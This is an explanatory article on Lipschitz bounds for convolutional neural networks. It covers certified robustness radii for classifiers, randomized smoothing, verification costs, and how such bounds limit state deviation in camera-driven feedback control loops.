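# Lipschitz-bounded convolutional neural networks and their robustness certificates in control

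## What a Lipschitz bound is, and where a convolutional network sits in a control loop

A Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If the bound is L, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who needed such a condition to guarantee that a differential equation has only one solution. In machine learning, the function is a neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations (layers) whose adjustable numbers (weights) come from training on examples.

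Convolutional neural networks are commonly used to process images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, lists autonomous vehicles among the systems that use deep networks for perception. Such a network turns images into numbers that help steer a machine, and the machine may swerve if a barely visible change in an image changes those numbers a lot. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the image, but it doesn't cover the rest of the machine, such as its camera, its motor and the momentum of its body.

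### Measuring change

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. For images, the usual measure is ℓ2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. For example, if two images have two pixels each, with values (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), the pixels differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The calculation is the same for a real photograph, but with more pixels.

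A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars stand for ℓ2 length. The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant. For the function that adds two numbers, f(a, b) = a + b, a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) covers a distance of √2 and changes the output by 2, a ratio of about 1.41. No other pair gives a larger ratio, so 1.41 is the constant. The number 5 is also a valid bound for this function, only a wasteful one. The difference between constant and bound matters throughout, because for real networks people almost always know a bound and almost never the constant.

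The Lipschitz constant of a linear function, which multiplies its input by a matrix, is the matrix's spectral norm. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (2a, b/2) doubles the vector (1, 0), halves the vector (0, 1), and scales the length of every other vector by a factor from 1/2 to 2, so its spectral norm is 2. Network layers usually add a fixed offset after the multiplication, but this doesn't change the Lipschitz constant because the offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

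### A convolutional layer as a matrix

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, a 3×3 kernel multiplies the nine pixels under it by its nine weights and adds the results to give one output pixel. Each output pixel is therefore a weighted sum of input pixels, so the layer is a linear map. For a 32×32 grey image, the matrix of this map has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, more than a million entries, but each row has at most nine nonzero entries. These are the kernel's weights, and their positions shift from row to row.

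This repetition makes the spectral norm easier to find. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) treats the case where the kernel wraps around at the image's edges, so that the left edge continues at the right. The matrix is then "doubly block circulant" (its blocks repeat in a cycle, as do the entries within each block), and its singular values are the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. Roughly, each singular value is the factor by which the kernel amplifies stripes of a particular width and direction.

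For example, a one-dimensional kernel that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour turns a uniform row, the smoothest pattern, into zeros. It doubles the finest pattern, an alternating row, from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (2, −2, 2, −2). The layer's spectral norm is 2.

With several colour or feature channels, the Fourier transform leaves one small matrix for each frequency, and the largest spectral norm among them is the norm of the layer. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that this result no longer holds when the image is padded with zeros instead of wrapped around, as in many networks, because the layer's matrix then has a different structure (doubly block Toeplitz). Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used a method that works however the edges are treated. It repeatedly applies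 the layer and then its transpose to a starting image, without writing out the matrix, and the growth per round approaches the square of the largest singular value.

### From one layer to the whole network

Between linear layers a network applies an activation function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU never pushes two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

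The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. If the input changes by size d, the first layer's output changes by at most L₁d, the second layer's by at most L₂L₁d, and so on through the last layer.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first convolution to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000, excluding any normalization layers. Scaman and Virmaux obtained 3.62 × 10⁷ for a copy of AlexNet with different weights, and thought this was probably well above the true constant.

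The product bound overshoots because it assumes each layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most. Suppose the first layer sends (a, b) to (2a, b/2) and the second sends (a, b) to (a/2, 2b). Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But applying both returns the original vector, so the true constant is 1.

Such mismatches accumulate in deep networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two-dimensional inputs and 20 neurons per layer, so that a fine grid search could closely approximate the true constant. The last column below is the product bound divided by the grid-search value.

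| Linear layers | Product bound | Grid search | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 5 times |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 times |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 times |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 times |

The true constant hardly grows over the first three rows, while the bound grows ninefold. According to their theory, if each layer has one dominant direction and those directions are random, every activation layer makes the product too large by another factor of about π. These are toy networks, and the same grid search is infeasible on an image with thousands of pixels.

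Computing the constant exactly would remove the problem, but it is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for all networks. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed on-off pattern the network is a linear map with its own spectral norm. The constant is the largest of these norms over all patterns that some input can produce. Twenty ReLUs allow about a million patterns, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved NP-hardness even for two-layer networks by encoding a known hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, in the weight matrices.

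*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-layer hardness result to every p-norm, the family of distance measures that includes ℓ2. With three or more layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard. So unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, any fast method that always returns a valid bound must be extremely loose on some networks. The paper also shows, under a standard assumption about computing time, that no method is in general essentially faster than going through the network's linear pieces one by one, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A few restricted families are easier. For input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, a fast algorithm exists when distance is measured as the sum of absolute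 changes.

Hardness is a worst-case property, so a particular network may be easier to analyse. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) analysed layers jointly and reported bounds nearly equal to the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Another approach is to choose the weights so that a bound holds from the start, as *LipKernel* (2024) does for convolution kernels.

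### Global and local bounds

The definition above gives a global bound, which holds for every pair of inputs, including images that no camera would produce. A local bound covers only inputs within some distance of one chosen input, and it can be much smaller. For example, a ReLU has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, but its local constant near the input −1 is 0 because its output there is always zero.

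The advantage shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. In the simulations of *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020), which covered AlexNet and two smaller networks, the local bounds rose with the size of the allowed change and approached the spectral norm of the layer's matrix for large changes. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) gave an algorithm that computes exact local constants for two other distance measures, the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change. They also proved that even approximating the constant is hard for those measures, so the algorithm cannot be fast on every network.

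Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the different quantities on one network. For AlexNet their proven bound is 2.51 × 10³. The largest local value they found numerically is of order 1, and the largest ratio among samples from ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, is 7.32 × 10⁻³. For the deeper GoogleNet, Zou and colleagues report a bound of 9.67 × 10¹² against a largest sampled ratio of 4.84 × 10⁻². (They compare energies, that is squared lengths, and concentrate on the convolutional part, so the AlexNet figures do not line up with the products above.)

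The small sampled ratios understate the network's sensitivity, so the larger bounds can't be dismissed as an artefact. The order-1 local value shows that ordinary samples miss directions in which the network is about a hundred times more sensitive in energy, or roughly ten times in length.

### Attacks and proofs

The constant came to matter because of those rare directions. Attacks on linear spam filters are older, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper, showed how to evade support vector machines and neural networks as well. They posed the attack as an optimization problem, minimizing the classifier's score within a maximum distance of the original input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. For every network and every sample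 they studied, they could produce a misclassified image that is hard to tell from the original.

Random noise rarely produces these changes. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests on 784-pixel digits, a crafted change with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 per pixel (an ℓ2 distance of about 1.8) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues considered the large layer bounds consistent with this fragility. They noted that a small enough bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that they exist.

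Robustness can be tested with attacks or certified with a Lipschitz bound. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the network's sensitivity, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better search may succeed. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that held against known attacks but failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones. A Lipschitz bound gives an upper limit on sensitivity that holds for every change of a given size, including changes nobody has thought of. For a classifier, it yields a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the answer cannot change.

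How easy a classifier is to certify also does not determine how robust it is. In the tutorial's example, a linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certified distances are tiny if its scores for the competing classes are close together. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it.

### The camera-driven loop

A classifier gives its answer and is done. In a feedback loop, each answer changes the next input. Consider a small vehicle that has to keep to a painted lane:

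1. The plant, which is the control engineer's word for the physical system, is in some state. The vehicle is 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre, say, and points slightly outwards.
2. The camera records an image of the road.
3. The network computes an output from that image.
4. The output becomes a command, such as a steering angle, either directly or after further calculation.
5. The steering motor carries out the command, the vehicle moves to its next state, and the camera records a new image from there.

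The network can serve as either a state estimator or a policy in this loop. A state estimator uses the image to estimate where the vehicle is, and a separate controller, often a short formula, computes the steering angle. A policy maps the image directly to a steering angle. The plant and policy, or the plant, estimator and controller, form a closed loop when connected in this way.

The bound's units depend on whether the network is an estimator or a policy. Suppose an estimator has a bound of 0.1 metres per unit of ℓ2 distance, and a disturbance changes the image by 0.5. The estimated position then moves by at most 5 centimetres. If the controller steers 10 degrees for each metre of error, the steering command changes by at most half a degree. A policy outputs the steering command directly, so its bound is already in degrees per unit of image distance and isn't multiplied by a separate controller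 gain.

Neither calculation includes the camera. If a slight shift of the vehicle moves a sharp black-and-white edge 100 pixels tall sideways by one pixel, then 100 pixel values change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is 10, twenty times the disturbance in the example. Half a degree of steering also doesn't determine where the vehicle ends up, because it changes the next image and so the next command. Whether such deviations die out or build up depends on the stability of the loop, and so on the plant as much as on the network. Fazlyab and colleagues name stability analysis as a use for tight bounds on a network controller.

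A control loop is safety-critical when its failure can injure someone or destroy something valuable. Brau and colleagues stress that tests on known cases are not enough for such a loop, because the evidence must also cover conditions that no one has tried. A loop is real-time when every command has a deadline. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, even the slowest cycle must finish within about 33 milliseconds, before the next image arrives.

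That deadline also limits which proofs can run on board. Complete verification either proves that a given output is robust or finds a counterexample. According to Brau and colleagues, it is too slow on networks large enough to be of interest, even for soft real-time use, where an occasional late answer is tolerable. Engineers can compute a global Lipschitz bound once, before deployment. A local bound holds only near a particular image, so the on-board computer would have to compute a new one for each image within the same 33 milliseconds.

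## What the bound proves about a single network

Commands and state estimates are continuous numbers, so their guarantee follows directly from the definition of the Lipschitz bound L. If the image changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most L · ε, whether the change comes from an attacker, a scratched lens or electrical noise.

When a network has several outputs, L · ε limits the Euclidean length of the change in the output vector. Suppose an estimator returns a vehicle's sideways and forward position in metres, and L · ε is 0.05. Either coordinate can change by as much as 5 centimetres, but only if the other doesn't change. If both change equally, each changes by at most about 3.5 centimetres.

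### From ε to pixels

It is hard to judge whether an ε of 0.1 is large without converting it into grey levels. One grey level is 1/255 of the full scale, so shifting all n values of an image by one grey level moves it an ℓ2 distance of √n/255. The same visible change is therefore a larger distance in a larger image.

| Image | Values | Distance for one grey level everywhere | 36/255 spread evenly |
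|---|---|---|---|
| 84×84, greyscale | 7,056 | 84/255, about 0.33 | 0.43 of a grey level |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | about 0.22 | 0.65 of a grey level |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | about 1.5 | 0.09 of a grey level |

The last column uses 36/255 (about 0.14) because it is a common test radius for 32×32 colour images. A perturbation of this size changes each value by less than one grey level if it is spread evenly over the image. It could instead change a single value by 36 grey levels, or nine values by 12 grey levels each.

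Suppose a policy has L = 10 degrees of steering per unit of distance and uses an 84×84 greyscale camera. If every pixel becomes one grey level brighter, the image moves a distance of 0.33, so the steering command changes by at most 10 × 0.33 = 3.3 degrees. If the vehicle can tolerate a change of only 1 degree, the bound guarantees that limit only for ε up to 0.1, which is about 25 grey levels in one pixel or 0.3 of a grey level in every pixel.

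The bound is very pessimistic for random noise. Noise of one grey level per pixel also has an ℓ2 length of about 0.33, so the bound again allows a change of 3.3 degrees. Suppose the policy is linear and responds to only one pattern of pixels, with a slope of exactly 10. Random noise spreads over 7,056 independent directions, and only about 1/84 of its length falls along that pattern, so the command typically changes by 0.04 degrees. The bound is larger because it must also cover the rare disturbance that lies entirely along the pattern, which an attacker would look for.

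Brightening every pixel by ten grey levels already moves an image a distance of 3.3, so ordinary changes in lighting, blur or viewpoint need a different kind of check.

### Weighting inputs and outputs differently

The ordinary bound weights all outputs equally, which is awkward when they have different units. A policy might return a steering angle in degrees and a throttle setting in percent, and one degree of steering may matter far more than one percent of throttle. The bound also weights all input channels equally, even if one is much noisier than the rest.

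*LipKernel* uses a more general condition with two weighting matrices, Q for the outputs and R for the inputs:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖_Q ≤ ‖x − y‖_R.

Here ‖v‖_Q is √(vᵀQv), a length in which some directions can count more than others. Q and R are symmetric and positive definite, so every nonzero change has a positive length. When Q is the identity matrix and R is L² times the identity, the condition is the ordinary Lipschitz bound.

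For the policy above, let R be 100 times the identity and let Q have the diagonal entries 100 for steering and 1 for throttle. Then

100 · (steering change)² + (throttle change)² ≤ 100 · ε².

For ε = 0.5, the steering angle changes by at most 0.5 degrees and the throttle by at most 5 percent. An ordinary bound would need L = 1 to give the same limit on steering, which would also unnecessarily limit the change in throttle to 0.5 percent.

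The input matrix R can encode the input errors an engineer expects. If the blue channel of a camera has three times as much noise as the others, a weight of 1/9 for blue makes a blue change of 0.3 count the same as a change of 0.1 in another channel, so the network must respond less to blue. Off-diagonal entries can target a combination of channels, such as red, green and blue rising together, as they roughly do when a scene gets brighter. For a classifier, Q can give more weight to the scores of the classes that matter most.

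However, R has one row and one column per input channel, and the same weights apply at every pixel, so an engineer can't use it to say that the road in the lower half of the picture matters more than the sky.

The condition can also be applied layer by layer. Each layer has its own pair of weighting matrices, and the output matrix of one layer is the input matrix of the next. If no layer's weighted output change exceeds its weighted input change, the same holds for the whole network, because the intermediate matrices cancel when the inequalities are added up, leaving only R at the input and Q at the output. A layer may therefore amplify some directions, provided that the next layer gives them less weight.

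### The certificate for a classifier

A classifier, such as one that reads traffic signs, computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores are continuous and obey the output bound, but the chosen class can change abruptly. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that the class cannot change until the image has moved a certain distance. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

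1. For another class to win, its score has to catch up with the winner's. The gap to be closed is M for the runner-up and at least M for every other class.
2. Suppose the winner's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b. The gap shrinks by a + b.
3. The output bound applies to all the scores together, so √(a² + b²) is at most L · ε.
4. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal. Each is then L · ε/√2, and their sum is √2 · L · ε.

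No rival can overtake the winner while √2 · L · ε is smaller than M. The certified radius is therefore

r = M / (√2 · L).

With scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. A cruder bound, which lets each of the top two scores change by the full L · ε, replaces √2 with 2 and gives a radius of only 0.35. The factor is √2 because L · ε limits the Euclidean norm of the two changes together.

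The factor depends on how one measures distance. Brau and colleagues state the certificate for all p-norms. The factor is 2 if image and score changes are both measured by their largest single entry, and 1 if both are measured by the sum of absolute changes.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a tighter version for networks that end in a fully connected layer, where each class has its own row of weights. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the network up to that layer and multiply it by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows. This length is never more than √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer, so the result is at least as tight as the simple formula. It is much tighter when the two rows are similar, because most changes in the last layer's input raise or lower both scores together.

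The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. The two are equal only if the margin shrinks at the fastest permitted rate all the way to that image. Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", which are designed to make them equal. With two classes, such a network outputs a single score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the score's slope is exactly 1 near the decision boundary. The absolute value of the score is then the distance to the boundary.

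### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarize a classifier in one number, its certified accuracy at a chosen ε. This is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows.

The certified figure is a lower limit on the share of test images on which the classifier is robust, since the certificate may be too weak to prove robustness for some of them. Attacks give an upper limit, since they may miss a change that would fool the classifier. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes the two figures as bracketing the true value. If a network certifies 55 of 100 images and an attack fails on 65, the number of images that are both correct and robust at that ε lies between 55 and 65.

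Certified accuracy can only be measured on labeled data. A vehicle on the road can compute the certified radius for each new image, but it can't check whether the network's prediction is correct.

### Stable but wrong

A certificate proves that an output is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate of correctness would need access to the correct answer at run time, and that no current method comes close to providing one.

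An estimator that ignores its input and always reports "centre of the lane" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no disturbance can change its output. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that such constant functions become the best solution if training demands an extremely large certified radius. For an estimator in a control loop, the total error is at most the error on the undisturbed image plus L · ε. The Lipschitz bound limits only the L · ε term, so the error on the undisturbed image has to be established by tests or another proof.

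### True but useless radii

A certificate can also be correct but too small to be useful, for example because the Lipschitz bound L is loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the usual way on 28×28 greyscale images, and half of the certified radii were below 0.012. A radius of 0.012 covers a change of one grey level in nine pixels. The median distance at which an attack succeeded was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

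They traced most of this gap to the bound itself, which was about 40 times their estimate of the true Lipschitz constant. Using a local constant instead of the global one would have gained only another 13%. They based the estimate on the steepest slopes they could find, and steeper ones may exist, so the factor of 40 may be somewhat too high.

To fix this, they included the bound in training by adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius. The correct class then had to outscore the others by enough to certify that radius. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, equivalent to changing every pixel by about nine grey levels. This exceeds the 0.97 at which attacks had fooled the ordinary network. It also rules out any single-pixel attack on more than half of the test images, because one pixel can't change by more than 1. The bound was now only about 1.4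 times the estimated constant.

The same training gave less encouraging results for a deeper network, a 16-layer residual network that classified photographs of house numbers. The certified radius was above 0.029 for more than half of the images, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.13 of a grey level. Yet 55% of the network's answers survived an attack of size 0.5. A stronger attack would probably change some of those answers, but much of the gap between the certified radii and the attack size is likely due to looseness in the bound.

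A small L doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because the margins may be small too. If a network has L = 100 and a margin of 5, its radius is 0.035. Dividing all its scores by 100 reduces L to 1 and the margin to 0.05, so the radius is still 0.035. Chiron and colleagues use this fact to distinguish confidence from robustness, because rescaling the scores can make a classifier's confidence more accurate but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

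A large margin does not by itself show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues use one small colour photograph to compare a conventional 56-layer network with a network whose L is 1. The conventional network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. The bounded network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.24.

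During training, the size of L does matter, because the usual loss function rewards large score differences, which a small L limits. In one comparison by Chiron and colleagues, a network trained with L = 1 was much less accurate than one trained with L = 32. A tight limit prevents the scores from changing quickly between similar images of different classes, so the network has to give those classes similar scores.

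Control commands can't be rescaled freely, because they are physical quantities such as steering angles. If two images 0.5 apart require steering angles that differ by 10 degrees, any policy that handles both correctly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. A policy constrained to L = 10 is therefore wrong on at least one of them.

### Complete verification

A Lipschitz certificate may fail to prove a true property, whereas a complete verifier, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample. It can also check properties of continuous outputs, such as whether a steering angle stays within two degrees.

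Exact verification can take a lot of computing time because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A common approach first computes upper and lower limits for every neuron. If these limits are too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier picks a ReLU, treats its "on" and "off" cases separately, and repeats the calculation for each. The number of cases can double with every split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines these steps on a graphics processor, took first place among entries from eleven teams in this year's contest for such tools.

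One set of problems in the contest uses 32×32 colour images and networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The total time limit for its 200 problems is 5.6 hours, or about 100 seconds each. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record about 3,000 images in that time. For VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the limit averages 20 minutes per problem. A tool that runs out of time has proved nothing, though many problems may take far less time than the limit.

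A Lipschitz certificate needs one run of the network, which the vehicle has to do anyway, plus a subtraction and a division, so the amount of computation is the same for every image. Incomplete verifiers need more computation than this but less than complete verifiers, since they skip the splitting and may return "unknown". Brau and colleagues consider even incomplete verifiers too slow for soft real-time use.

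The two approaches also tend to cover different sets of changes. Robustness problems in the contest typically let each pixel change by up to a fixed amount, which defines a box around the image, whereas an ℓ2 certificate covers a ball. The largest such box that fits inside a ball of radius r lets each of the n values change by at most r/√n. The median radius of 1.02 in Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiment therefore guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. They acknowledge that an earlier method, which was designed for boxes and needed much more computation, had certified 0.1 per pixel for over 94% of images with the same network design.

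### Randomized smoothing

Both methods so far analyse the network's weights, but randomized smoothing needs no access to them. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and takes the most frequent answer. The certificate applies to this "smoothed" classifier, not to the original network.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give its certified radius as

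r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. With 99% and 1% it is 0.58.

Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an image also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of copies by d, and if d is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the two clouds largely overlap. The probability of each answer can therefore change only gradually, however erratic the original network is. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then Φ⁻¹ of each probability has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ. For σ = 0.25,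 moving the image by 0.25 can lower Φ⁻¹ of a 90% majority by at most 1, from 1.28 to 0.28, which leaves a 61% majority.

The difference between two such values has a Lipschitz bound of 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula above. The factor is 2 rather than √2 because the theorem bounds each class separately, with no joint bound on the two.

The bound depends only on the noise, so smoothing works for networks of any design and size. This includes networks with standard attention layers, which Brau and colleagues report have no finite Lipschitz constant.

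Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a deep network. Salman and colleagues estimate them from samples, with a safety margin, so the certificate holds only with high probability. More confidence requires more samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds or thousands of runs per image, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives tens of thousands, and *RRISE* (2026) gives around 100,000 for high-confidence guarantees. Fitting even 1,000 runs between two camera frames would leave 33 microseconds for each run.

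Faster versions of the sampling procedure are appearing. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities and report speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4. *RRISE* replaces the sampling for each image with a single run of a surrogate model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a quick test to accept many images without the full procedure. It limits how often, on average, the test accepts an image that isn't robust, assuming future images come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In a control loop, the commands influence which images come next, so an engineer would have to show that this assumption still holds.

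Smoothing can also produce continuous commands by averaging the policy's output over the noisy images. If the output has a limited range, the theorem implies that the average has a Lipschitz bound of about 0.4 times the range divided by σ. For steering angles between −30 and 30 degrees and σ = 0.25, this is about 96 degrees per unit of image distance, nearly ten times the L of the policy in the earlier example. More noise lowers the bound but obscures more of the image the policy steers by, and a σ of 0.25 is already 64 grey levels per pixel.

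## What the bound proves about a feedback loop

A limit on the error in a single command doesn't limit how far the vehicle drifts, because each wrong command also affects the next one. Proving a limit on the drift requires additional facts about the plant.

### How an error spreads

Start with a policy that reads the state directly, without a camera, and suppose every reading is off by at most ε. Three numbers describe the loop:

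- L is the policy's Lipschitz bound.
- b is the gain with which commands enter the plant. Changing a command by some amount changes the next state by at most b times that amount.
- λ is the contraction factor of the loop without measurement errors. If two copies of this loop start from different states, the distance between them shrinks to at most λ times its size at each step, where λ is below 1.

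Now compare a loop that has measurement errors with an undisturbed loop that starts from the same state.

1. The measurement error changes the command by at most L · ε.
2. The changed command moves the next state by at most b · L · ε.
3. Any gap d that already exists between the two loops shrinks to at most λ · d during the same step, so the new gap is at most λ · d + b · L · ε.
4. Starting from zero, the gap is therefore at most b · L · ε after one step, b · L · ε · (1 + λ) after two, and b · L · ε · (1 + λ + λ²) after three. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − λ).

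The state thus deviates by at most

b · L · ε / (1 − λ).

This limit holds for every sequence of errors up to ε, including one that an attacker chooses while watching the vehicle.

For example, suppose a plant has a single state x and follows the rule x′ = 1.2x + u, where x′ is the next state and u is the command. Without control, any offset grows by 20% per step. The policy u = −0.7x turns the rule into x′ = 0.5x, so the offset halves at each step. Here b = 1, L = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, which gives a deviation of at most 0.7ε/0.5 = 1.4ε.

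The limit is exact for this loop. If the sensor always reads 1 centimetre too high, the state settles 1.4 centimetres from its target. If the error changes sign at every step, the state ends up swinging by only about 0.47ε, because each push partly cancels the previous one.

*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a bound of this form for policies that imitate an expert. Training uses recorded states and the expert's commands, and keeps the policy's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. If the learned command differs from the expert's by at most m at any state in the region of interest, the total command error is at most L · ε + m. The deviation from the expert's undisturbed path is then at most b · (L · ε + m)/(1 − λ), with λ taken from the expert's loop. In the example above, an imitation error of 0.1 would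 add at most 0.2 to the deviation.

Al Makdah and colleagues also bound m, but the bound holds only with a probability that depends on the number of demonstrations. At a state that no demonstration visited, the learned policy and the expert can differ by at most their difference at the nearest recorded state, plus the most that each policy can change between the two states. A larger L loosens this bound.

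### Stable loops that do not contract at every step

A contraction factor below 1 is a stronger requirement than stability. In one of Al Makdah and colleagues' simulations, the commands change a vehicle's velocity, and the state consists of its position and velocity errors. Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre off its path and moving away at 0.1 metres per second. After one time step of 0.1 seconds, it is 1.01 metres off whatever the command, because the command changes only the velocity during that step. The Euclidean length of the state therefore rises from 1.005 to at least 1.01.

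No policy can therefore achieve λ < 1 for this vehicle in Euclidean distance, although many policies stabilize it. The theorem's conditions imply that the expert brings every state closer to the target in one step, so the theorem doesn't cover this simulation when distance is Euclidean.

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a weaker definition of contraction, which allows the distance between two trajectories to grow for a while before it shrinks. After t steps, the distance must be at most β · λᵗ times the initial distance, where β is the overshoot. The effect of each command error is then at most β · b · L · ε, and this bound shrinks by the factor λ per step. Summing the bounds gives a total deviation of at most β · b · L · ε/(1 − λ). For a plant with several states, β can be large, and the network gives no information about its size.

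### Too small a bound rules out stability

Changing the policy to reduce L also changes λ, so a smaller L is not necessarily better. The table shows the effect on the plant x′ = 1.2x + u under the policy u = −kx, whose Lipschitz constant is k.

| k | Factor per step | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3ε |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4ε |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2ε |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 10ε |

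A weak policy hardly reacts to measurement errors, but it also corrects their effects slowly, so the effects accumulate. A policy with k = 2 overshoots the target at every step, so the effects of errors that alternate in sign add up. The policy with k = 1.2 is four times as sensitive as the one with k = 0.3, yet its state deviates less than half as much.

L also has a minimum, however the policy is trained. Suppose a policy, linear or not, gives a zero command at x = 0. The size of its command at any other state is at most L · |x|, so the next state's size is at least 1.2|x| − L · |x|. The state can shrink only if L exceeds 0.2. With a smaller bound, the vehicle never gets closer to its target from any starting point. If offsets grow by a factor a per step without control, the same argument requires L to exceed (a − 1)/b.

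A Lipschitz constant above the minimum doesn't guarantee a stable loop. The policy u = +0.7x has the same constant as u = −0.7x, but it pushes the state away from zero and gives x′ = 1.9x. Limited motor strength can also make the loop fail. If commands can't exceed 1 in size, the policy that cuts off −0.7x at ±1 still has L = 0.7, but the state keeps growing from any starting point beyond ±5. From x = 6, for example, the next state is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2.

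A plant that coasts without control, such as the vehicle of Al Makdah and colleagues, has no such minimum, because even weak commands eventually bring it back. Their expert has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51, and a policy with a limit of 1 learned to copy it exactly. A policy with a limit of 0.1 tracked the path worse when measurements were exact, but measurement errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance, while the expert's became worse. They conclude that robustness may generally trade off against performance under normal conditions. For the unstable plant in the table, however, lowering k from 1.2 to 0.3 worsens both.

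### Adding the camera

A policy that steers by images responds to the state only through the camera. If the image changes by at most C for each unit of change in the state, the policy's response to the state has a Lipschitz bound of L · C. The requirement for the plant above therefore becomes L · C > 0.2.

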